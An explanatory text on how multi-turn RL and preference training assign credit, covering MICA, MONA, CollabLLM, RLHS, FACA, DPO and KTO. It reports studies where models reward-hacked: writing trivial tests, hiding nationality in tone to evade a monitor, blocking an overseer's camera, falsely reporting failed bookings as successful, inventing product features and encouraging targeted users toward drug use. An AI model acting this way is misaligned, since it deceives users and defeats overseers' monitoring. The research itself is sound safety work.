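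Their solution was a user simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements midway and refusing to clarify. They then froze the simulator and used it to train agents, with a single task reward for each whole conversation, which can include the agent's tool calls as well as its messages. These agents outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulators not used to train either group.

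### Dividing the credit among turns

A conversation can go well despite one poor message. If the only reward is a final score, training reinforces every message in that conversation equally, including the poor one. These errors average out over enough conversations, but the number needed is large when conversations are long. Two papers from 2026 add a reward after each turn in emotional conversations, where a simulator tracks how the user feels.

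Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, represent the user's unmet emotional needs as a point in three dimensions, where the origin means the user has no unmet needs. A judge model updates the point after each message. The reward for a turn is how much closer the point has moved to the origin.

Say the distance starts at 10 and is 8, 9 and 4 after three turns. The rewards are 2, −1 and 5. The second message made things slightly worse, but it may have asked the question that allowed the third to help so much. There are several ways to credit it:

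- Its immediate reward is −1, which discourages it.
- Its undiscounted return, the sum of its own and all later rewards, is −1 + 5 = 4. That is the distance before the message (8) minus the final distance (4). The message couldn't affect the distance before it, so only the final outcome matters.
- Its discounted return multiplies each later reward by a factor γ for every turn of delay. With γ = 0.95, the value used in MICA, this gives −1 + 0.95 × 5 = 3.75.

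A discount factor of 0.95 per turn reduces rewards only slightly over a few turns, but the conversations in this study run to 15 or 30 turns. The first message's return includes about 49% of a reward given on the last turn of a 15-turn conversation, and about 23% in a 30-turn conversation.

MICA weights the discounted return and the immediate reward equally. For the second message, this gives 0.5 × 3.75 + 0.5 × (−1), or about 1.4. The actual method first normalises both quantities against a group of four conversations sampled from the same prompt, even though the conversations' states diverge after the first message.

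Ignoring normalisation, the current turn's reward has a weight of 1 because it counts in both halves, while the next turn's reward counts only in the return and has a weight of 0.475. A message that sets the user back by one unit is therefore worth it only if it gains more than 2.1 units on the next turn, compared with 1.05 under the return alone. The incentivized episode still lasts until the end of the conversation, since every later reward has some weight, but the incentive to plan ahead is half as strong as with the return alone. If the trainer put all the weight on the immediate reward, the episode for each message would shrink to one turn, however long the conversation.

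Zhang and colleagues trained four open models with MICA and with other methods. The table shows scores on EMPA, the emotional-support benchmark from which they also built the training environment:

| What each message's update uses | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.7 | 13.3 | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| Sum of rewards for the whole conversation (GRPO) | 28.2 | 33.7 | 56.8 | 73.6 |
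| Immediate reward only (a version of REINFORCE++) | 50.3 | 36.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 |
| Immediate reward and discounted return (MICA) | 58.2 | 41.5 | 68.4 | 84.2 |

All three training methods used the same per-turn rewards, so their results differ mainly because of how they distribute those rewards. The method with a one-turn horizon beat the one that credits every message with the whole conversation's reward, probably because a sum over 15 turns is noisy and barely distinguishes between messages, rather than because planning has little value. MICA also looks ahead but separates the turns, and it did best. When the researchers varied the weight on the return, values from 0.5 to 0.7 worked best, and higher weights produced longer conversations. Gains on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence that the models had not trained on, were much smaller, at 1.3 to 4.2 points.

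#### Keeping the final outcome separate

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, keep the final outcome as a separate reward that all turns share. Their simulated user has two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for willingness to engage with the model. The final values determine the outcome, from −1 for a clear breakdown to +1 for a realistic success. The trainer compares this with the outcomes of other conversations from the same prompt to get an advantage for the whole conversation, then adjusts it for each turn:

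A_turn = A_conversation + 15 · ( r_turn − r_mean )

Here r_turn is the immediate change in the user's state, and r_mean is the average of those changes over the conversation. Suppose a conversation has an advantage of 0.3 and three turns with changes of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.05. The mean change is 0.02, so the adjustments are 0, −0.45 and +0.45, and the three messages have advantages of 0.3, −0.15 and 0.75. The adjustments sum to zero, so the average over the turns is still 0.3.

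For an individual message, though, the adjustment matters a great deal. The second message now has a negative advantage although the conversation went well, even if it made the third message work. Because the mean is subtracted, a message that helps a later turn also lowers its own adjustment by raising r_mean.

One can estimate how much this shortens the horizon by considering an eight-turn conversation in which success is 40 points from the start on both scales and outcomes for the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3. A message's advantage rises by about 0.21 if it immediately improves both of the user's numbers by one point, but only by about 0.06 if the same improvement comes at a later turn, so immediate improvement counts more than three times as much. Both improvements raise the conversation's advantage by 0.083, but the adjustment adds another 0.131 for the immediate one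 and subtracts 0.019 for the later one.

The adjustment helped. With it, training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 213 test scenarios from −22.4 to +22.4. The score reached only −4.9 without per-turn rewards, and +10.0 with per-turn rewards but no subtraction of the mean. On a different simulator, not used in training, the fully trained model's score rose from −23.7 to +16.6. Accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems fell slightly, from 70.0% to 67.9%.

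A short horizon seems especially likely to do harm in scenarios where the user pressures the model, which has to refuse something while staying on good terms with the user. A refusal usually makes the user less happy at once, and all 15 models that Zhu and colleagues first tested scored below zero in these scenarios. Yet per-turn rewards helped here too: the trained 8-billion-parameter model reached +0.2, against −16.0 without them. Either a good refusal makes the user only slightly less happy in the short run, or eight turns are too few for the difference to show.

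### The case for a shorter horizon

Longer episodes also create more opportunities for reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step hacks, in which an early action looks harmless and earns reward only in combination with a later one, so an overseer who examines each step may find nothing wrong.

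The Google DeepMind team proposes to update each action on its own reward alone, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. The reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn to plan. The team calls this myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. The approval must be a forecast that doesn't depend on what the action led to. Carlsmith excludes forecasts when he measures the incentivized episode, so under MONA the episode is one step long, even though the agent may learn to plan far ahead.

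Standard RLHF on unrolled conversations works in much the same way, because a labeller who approves of a clarifying question is also forecasting how the conversation will go. If the reward model in the spreadsheet example had scored the question higher than the guess, the policy would have learned to ask.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using identical rewards for both methods. The methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

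In one environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a hidden set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. These results are averages over ten training runs per method. However, the researchers had told the model to begin as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

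In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made better decisions than was possible without knowing the nationality, although a monitor almost never found it mentioned. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it used the tone to make its decision in the second step. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's was unaffected.

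The monitor may not have taught the model to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start.

The third environment was a grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Here the researchers varied the horizon, the number of future steps that counted. With a horizon of one step, the agent did the task properly, and as the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. But when the overseer's forecasts were poor, a one-step agent often failed to do the task and needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed.

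A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several such schemes, including signals hidden in their opening bids, but always went back to normal bidding. The researchers suspect a problem with their training set-up.

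An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such an agent could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. A chatbot can still flatter the user in a single message, and the programming model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day and preferred better monitoring.

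They also describe a compromise that counts the rewards of the next few steps and uses the overseer's forecast for the rest. Unlike discounting, this gives no direct weight to rewards beyond the cutoff. Those rewards can still have an indirect effect, because they shape the agent's later actions, which affect the rewards within the cutoff. For a chatbot, counting one extra turn would let a clarifying question earn credit from the answer that follows it. It would also allow the trick with the trivial tests, which takes only two steps.

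## Scoring one response by what follows it

A trainer can update the policy on a single response and still take its consequences into account when scoring it. A rater or reward model can predict the consequences, a simulated user can continue the conversation for a judge to score, or the trainer can wait for the user's next reaction and base the score on that. Any of these methods could reward a clarifying question for the answer it leads to, but they differ in how much of the later conversation they cover and in which scoring errors the policy can exploit.

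### Predicting the consequences

In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, the coins arrive at time 5 and affect an update at time 6. He also considers a variant in which a supervisor predicts at time 2 how many coins the action will bring, and the trainer applies an update based on that prediction at time 3. If the supervisor is always right, the two procedures produce identical updates. One could then argue that the episode reaches time 5 in both cases, as if information about the coins had travelled back in time. Even if the supervisor is only fairly accurate, the updates vary with events that haven't happened yet.

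Carlsmith still leaves predictions out, which is partly a choice of definition. He wants the incentivized episode to depend on ordinary causal influence, and he wants to avoid the philosophical problems of including predictions.

The distinction also matters in practice. Suppose a thief takes the coins at time 4. An update at time 6 can reflect the theft, but an update at time 3 relies on a prediction, which may miss the theft because no predictor is perfect. Training on predictions rewards a policy whenever the supervisor expects coins, whether or not any arrive.

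A short episode doesn't guarantee short-range goals. Carlsmith imagines a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. The model might learn to seek the immediate reward, but if the supervision is good enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that aims at long-term profit. Carlsmith accepts that training then pushes the model directly towards a long-term goal, but he still calls it a beyond-episode goal because the profits themselves never affect the gradients.

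### Is a simulated future a prediction?

One way to test whether an event lies inside the episode is to keep the response fixed, change the event, and check whether the update changes. A simulated user's reply, which depends partly on the response, passes this test because a different reply would have led to a different score. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, makes a similar distinction. It calls a task interactive if the model's choices causally affect what it observes later, and it counts user simulators as well as people. A recorded transcript doesn't qualify, because the next message is the same whatever the model writes.

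But nothing that happens to a real user can change the update. The simulation is only a forecast of how the conversation with the person who wrote the original prompt would continue, written out as dialogue instead of made in a rater's head. The incentivized episode therefore includes the simulated turns but not the real turns they stand for.

### Playing the conversation forward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each response with simulated continuations. A second language model plays the user and talks with the assistant for up to w more turns. The trainer scores the resulting conversation, repeats the simulation a few times and takes the mean:

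MR(m) = average of R( conversation so far + m + simulated continuation )

MR is the multiturn-aware reward for response m. The conversation's score, R, combines how well the final product matches a known solution, a penalty for length, and a judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was. The experiments used a window of two further turns and three continuations per response.

Averaging over several continuations can change which reply ranks higher. For the spreadsheet user, asking a question scored 0.73 on average and guessing scored 0.62. If the trainer plays out only one continuation of each reply, the guess still scores higher 64% of the time, because a lucky guess beats even a successful question. With averages over three continuations, the guess scores higher only 34% of the time. This affects algorithms such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs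 of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. If the trainer keeps only the ranking from one continuation, it would usually mark the guess as the better response.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task: writing a document, solving a coding problem and solving a hard mathematics problem. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to start out vague, avoid effort and make occasional mistakes. The table compares one trained version with the original model, and with the original model prompted to ask questions:

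| Model | Document similarity (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Maths accuracy | Interactivity on documents (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Original, prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The reported 18.5% average gain in task performance is relative. In absolute terms, the trained model beat the prompted one by about two to four points. The gain in interactivity is much larger, but training rewarded interactivity directly.

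A smaller experiment on the document task varied only the look-ahead, using the same scoring formula with windows of zero, one, two and three turns. Longer windows generally gave better documents and shorter conversations. The researchers chose two turns to limit the cost. Conversations in their training data averaged about five turns, so a two-turn window often covers much of what remains. However, a question that helps only after the window closes gets no credit for that help.

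If the current policy generates the conversations, scoring them as a whole still gives an average policy-gradient update that reflects each message's effect on the outcome. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they call their own reward causal and whole-conversation scoring merely correlational. Sampling several continuations from the same point estimates that effect with less noise but requires more simulation. The online versions of CollabLLM also use the current policy for the assistant's later turns, which avoids the stale estimates that Shani and colleagues suspected in their single-turn-value baseline.

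The trained model became more likely to ask questions in general. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original model. It also answered 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. This may be partly because a simulated user who patiently answers everything leaves little penalty for asking an unnecessary question.

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an anonymous assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM and the work took 10.4% less time. Some participants complained that it asked them to repeat information they had already given.

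### Showing the rater what happened

A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice on which television to buy until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that ratings given at the end of a chat reward the chatbot for raising expectations, which it can do by lying. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates the user's decision and its outcome before asking for a rating.

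A rater without hindsight imagines the outcome using beliefs that the chatbot has just influenced. In RLHS, a separate world model (a language model that simulates outcomes) generates the outcome instead, and the trainer can keep the chatbot's words out of that model's prompt. The chatbot can then affect the outcome only through the user's decision. For example, if the chatbot describes an ordinary television as 8K, a simulated user who buys it still receives an ordinary television.

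The main experiment simulated a shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper. It chose a product or walked away, was told whether the product met the shopper's requirement, and gave a preference between two chatbot services. The researchers collected 10,000 of these preferences for each type of consultation to use in training.

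They also measured each shopper's utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1. When they trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on ratings given before the outcome, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its shoppers' average utility was −0.71. When they trained it on ratings given with hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and the average utility was +0.18.

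The researchers then tested models based on Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who went shopping with pre-generated chatbot answers and rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
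| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, which is why ordinary feedback would miss the problem. The study used assigned requirements and an imaginary shop, so nobody lost money, but real people made the decisions.

#### Where the hindsight enters training

RLHS can use either DPO or PPO, and the choice changes the length of the episode. With DPO, the simulated outcome determines which of two responses the trainer reinforces. With PPO, the preferences only train a reward model, which then scores new responses without a simulated purchase. By Carlsmith's definition, the PPO version is therefore back to scoring responses by prediction, although the reward model has learned from simulated outcomes. Both versions reached a utility of 0.18 with Llama-2-7B, so DPO's longer episode brought no visible advantage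 in this simulated shop.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about longer futures. Suppose later rewards shrink by a factor γ per step and the rater sees N steps of what follows. The unseen remainder can then change the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0 steps, about 3.1 for 10 and about 1.1 for 20. It covers only the steps the rater doesn't see, so it excludes errors the simulator makes in the visible steps. The experiments revealed the result of only one decision, so they provide little evidence about long futures.

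### Using the next message

Users often reveal how the last exchange went without rating it, either by supplying the information the assistant asked for or by objecting. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) turn these reactions into a training signal called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA).

Their agents handle customer-service requests and may send messages and call several tools before the user speaks again. FACA treats everything between two user messages as one segment and assigns the next user message a value:

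- +1 if the user confirms, finishes the conversation or gives information the agent requested.
- 0 if the reply is vague or invalid.
- −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges the solution or changes their mind.

The trainer compares this value with the reactions at the same point in other conversations that started from the same prompt, and adds half the result to an advantage based on whether the whole task succeeded:

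A_segment = A_outcome + 0.5 · A_reaction

Suppose two of four conversations succeed, and the user objects to the second segment in two of the four. After normalisation, success and a good reaction each score +1, while failure and an objection each score −1. If the user objected to the second segment but the conversation later succeeded, that segment gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The trainer still reinforces it, but less than a segment the user liked in a successful conversation.

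The reaction term for each segment counts only the reaction in the next message, while the outcome term still counts the result at the end of the conversation. Asking for missing information can therefore earn credit as soon as the user supplies it, and again if the task succeeds.

To test the reaction term, Zhao and colleagues trained the same models with the outcome term alone. They kept everything else the same, including the simulated user, the visible dialogue, the starting model, the data and the optimizer. With three training runs per method, average success across nine benchmark domains rose from 34.7% with the outcome term alone to 40.6% with FACA for Qwen3-8B, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for Qwen3-14B.

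Most of this gain came from the two Telecom domains, where the user has to operate a device and report back. For the 14-billion-parameter model, success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% in one and from 50.6% to 82.7% in the other. Its average gain over the remaining seven domains was about 0.4 points, compared with 2.7 for the smaller model.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Telecom benefits because its users' replies are so informative about whether the last step worked. But their reinforcement learning used only airline and retail tasks, so the agents must have learned something elsewhere that transferred to Telecom. They may have become more likely to hand control back to the user. In one Telecom task the researchers examined, the FACA agent did this after two rejected tool calls, while the outcome-only agent kept attempting actions that only the user could perform.

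The timing of the reactions seems to matter. In a separate comparison with one run per condition, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% with FACA and 34.7% with outcomes alone. It scored 33.9% when each reaction was credited to a segment one step away from the correct one, and 32.7% when reactions were randomly counted as good or bad.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the customer in this training, and no real users took part. With each message, it produced a private label for its own behaviour, which the trainer could read but the agent could not. Real customers don't label their messages, so a deployed version would have to infer the reaction from the text. Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work.

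Phan and colleagues use the next message in more detail. Their simulated user also writes a private thought about the agent's last response. A "coach" turns the thought and the next message into short notes on what the user needed, and a copy of the agent, given these notes, re-scores the original response token by token. The notes can identify which part of a response missed the user's need, whereas FACA gives every token in the segment the same value. Adding this feedback to multi-turn reinforcement learning improved the agents under all nine simulated users in the evaluation.

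### Training on approval

FACA combines reactions with a verified task outcome. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when approval is the only reward. In each round, simulated users talked to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the trainer labelled the best-rated conversations good and the worst-rated bad, and the model trained on those labels. The researchers deliberately made the users' feedback easy to game.

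In one setting, a booking tool failed but the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, rated encouragement highly, and the model learned to encourage them. This happened within a few rounds, even though the model started with safety training.

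When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model still learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while advising the other 98% appropriately. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed.

This happened in conversations of only one or two turns. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. A short episode therefore offers little protection if the user's approval is easy to manipulate. It may even increase the danger, because bad advice usually does its harm after the user has rated it. In one setting, users who followed the model's advice to do something harmful had a pleasant simulated experience and rated the model's later replies more highly. The conversation ended before any long-term harm could appear. Williams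 and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When GPT-4o-mini filtered harmful conversations out of the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

Later work supports the main concern but with less extreme behaviour. Liang and colleagues did not set out to create gullible users, but their chatbots still learned to invent product features when the rating came before the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which studied "Love Reactions" from real users, is more encouraging about approval as a measurement. Its reward model's predictions of the reaction rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate across ten past model updates, and the reactions were also associated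 with users staying longer. But the study warns that this reward alone would favour a positive tone too heavily, and recommends separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Zhao and colleagues cite it as a documented case of reward hacking when training optimises the signal too strongly.

In that system, real reactions train a reward model, which then predicts the reaction to each new response. Using real feedback therefore doesn't by itself lengthen the episode. The episode gets longer only if the trainer waits for the real reaction to a response and uses it to update the language model on that response.

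### Longer reach and larger errors

With predictions, the episode still ends at the rating, while CollabLLM's simulations extend it by up to two turns. If the trainer uses an actual reaction directly, the episode lasts until the user responds. The benefit of any extension depends on how closely the events in it resemble what real users do and want.

Small errors in simulating user behaviour can reverse which response training favours. In the spreadsheet example, asking is better than guessing only if at least 74% of users answer the question. If simulated users answer 90% of the time, the policy learns to ask, even if only 60% of real users would answer. Simulators built to imitate real users are more accurate than off-the-shelf models, but the purpose-built simulators that Phan and colleagues tested were still off by up to 10.3 percentage points in estimating an agent's success rate with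 real users. Simulating more turns gives such errors more chances to accumulate, because each turn builds on the ones before it.

RLHS removes one source of error by not showing the chatbot's claims to the world model. Liang and colleagues found that even a weak simulator helped, with PPO training reaching a utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B served as its own world model. But the chatbot can still exploit errors in the world model that it cannot change. If the world model wrongly expects one brand of television to last forever, the chatbot can earn more reward by recommending that brand.

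Using real reactions avoids mistakes in predicting what users will do next, but not users' own mistakes. A customer who praises a chatbot before the television they bought arrives is still guessing how good the television will be. A trainer who uses that praise has the customer's actual reaction to the conversation, but only a guess about the purchase.

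## Direct preference optimization: training on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but drops the reward model and the sampling stage. Each training example is a stored pair of responses to one prompt, one of which a rater preferred. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found this at least as effective as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. The model generates no text during this training, so the usual idea of an episode as one attempt at a task fits DPO badly.

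### From the reward to the loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective. For a prompt x, the trainer wants the policy that maximises

J = Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where π_ref is the reference policy, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

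π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The exponential favours responses with high rewards, and Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for r and substitute it into J, which gives

J = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when π equals π*.

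Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 0.2 and 0. With β = 0.1, the exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and 1, Z is about 4.19, and the optimal policy chooses the better response 88% of the time. With β = 1, the penalty is ten times as strong, and the optimal policy chooses the better response only 55% of the time.

For a real language model, nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets around this by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

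r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and it cancels. The trainer then puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π* and uses the reward model's loss:

−log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

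Every quantity in this loss is easy to compute from two language models. If the two responses answered different prompts, two different Z terms would remain, so the method would fail.

The cancelled term is another form of the constant c(x) that comparisons cannot determine in a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adding a suitable function of the prompt to any reward function turns it into the form β · log( π / π_ref ), which they call the implicit reward. DPO therefore loses no information that the comparisons could have revealed.

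### One weight for two responses

Write ρ_w and ρ_l for the log-ratios, log( π / π_ref ), of the preferred and rejected responses. One step of training on a pair changes the parameters in proportion to

β · w · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ], where w = σ( β · (ρ_l − ρ_w) )

In policy-gradient terms, the preferred response has an advantage of +βw and the rejected one −βw. The weight w is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, of ranking the rejected response above the preferred one. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and w is 0.5.

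Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The weight is σ(0.1 × (−1 − 2)) = σ(−0.3), or about 0.43. If the rejected response's log-ratio were −20 instead, the weight would be σ(−2.2), or about 0.10. The preferred response would have the same text, label and probability, but its update would be less than a quarter as large, because the policy already separates the two responses clearly. If the log-ratios were reversed, with −20 for the preferred response and +2 for the rejected one, the weight would be about 0.90.

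Each response's comparison set therefore contains exactly one other response, which affects the update through both the label and the weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight can make the language model degenerate.

Training gives neither response credit for affecting the other. The preferred response's multiplier contains no extra term for beating the rejected one. When a model writes the two responses separately, as with MTPO's pairs of conversations, neither can change the other's text.

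### Stored pairs and old consequences

In the original recipe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people label the pairs, and the trainer then optimises the policy on this fixed dataset. *WavAlign* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue models, calls DPO offline because it needs no new samples during optimisation and its results depend on the quality and coverage of the stored preferences.

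Later consequences can therefore affect training only if they influenced the label, as the simulated purchases did in Liang and colleagues' shop. Nothing that happens after labelling can change a pair, whether the trainer uses it the next day or a year later.

Sometimes not even the labeller's impression counts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes pairs in which the preferred response came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and the rejected one from a version with 0.6 billion parameters. The size of the model that wrote the response decides the label, on the assumption that the larger model usually writes better. No consequence of either response could have changed it. (The developers also used pairs that a GPT model had judged.)

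Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode is hard to apply when other models generated the preference pairs, because the policy learns from their behaviour without acting itself.

Developers can also alternate between sampling new pairs from the current policy and training on them, as in CollabLLM's online version. Each round adds new data on the consequences of the current policy's responses, but training within a round still uses stored pairs.

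### When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, the loss is about 0.55. If the log-ratios fall to −5 and −20, the loss drops to about 0.20 because the gap has widened from 3 to 15, even though the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than under the reference model.

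In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though the loss goes down. The lost probability has to go to other responses. This is harmless if those responses mean the same thing as the preferred one, but they may mean the opposite.

The researchers showed this with single prompts and one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the probability moved to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went mainly to variants such as lowercase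 "yes".

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. For example, the representations of "No" and "Never" are similar, so lowering the probability of "Never" also lowers that of "No". The update follows the difference between the two representations. Subtracting one from the other largely removes the negative meaning they share, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. They turned this analysis into a score that measures how similar the model's internal representations of two whole responses are.

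The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop and worked better than adding an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred responses.

In RLHF with fresh samples, the policy would soon start to produce the wrong "Yes", and the reward model could then give it a low score. Offline DPO has no such correction. A response that appears in no pair can become common without anyone judging it, so a list of the samples in an update doesn't show everything the update changes.

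### Learning from single labels

Many kinds of feedback don't come in pairs. For example, a user who presses a thumbs-down button judges one response without seeing an alternative. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization for such data. The method is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

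KTO needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. With log-ratio ρ and reference point z, the value of a response is

- σ( β · (ρ − z) ) if it is desirable
- σ( β · (z − ρ) ) if it is undesirable

Training raises this value, with a separate coefficient for each label. The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy might give. Ethayarajh and colleagues reason that people judge an output against everything the model could have written, whereas DPO compares it with a single rejected response.

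In practice, the trainer estimates z from other examples in the batch, most of which answer other prompts. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy, describes a global baseline that the trainer estimates with a moving average. A response's update can therefore depend on text unrelated to its prompt. For a desirable response with a log-ratio of 2, again with β = 0.1, the slope of σ gives a weight of 0.25 if z is also 2. If the policy has drifted so far on other examples that z is 22, the weight drops to about 0.10.

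Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when its training data were DPO's pairs split into single examples. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. Like DPO, KTO can account for a response's later effects only as far as the person or model that labeled it did. It differs from DPO in comparing each response with a sample of responses to various prompts, rather than with one other response to the same prompt.

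### DPO token by token

The derivation of DPO treats a response as one action. In *From r to Q\** (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derive the same loss with each token as a separate action. Let V(s) be the value of an unfinished text s, meaning the reward that the optimal policy can expect from there on, allowing for the KL penalty. If token a turns s into s′, then

β · log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

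The log-ratio of a token thus measures any immediate reward plus the change in V. Suppose V is 0.5 at the prompt and 0.7 halfway through the response, and the complete response scores 0.9. The implicit reward is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the first half and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for the second.

Summing over the tokens cancels the intermediate values and leaves 0.4, the final score minus the value at the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that starting value, so it cancels in the comparison, just as Z(x) did. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the response, so the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

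The researchers found that a trained model's token log-ratios locate credit within a response to some extent, and that a simple search for high-probability continuations improved the output. But the training update applies the same multiplier, +βw, to every token of the preferred response, so any finer credit emerges only because the model learns from many pairs.

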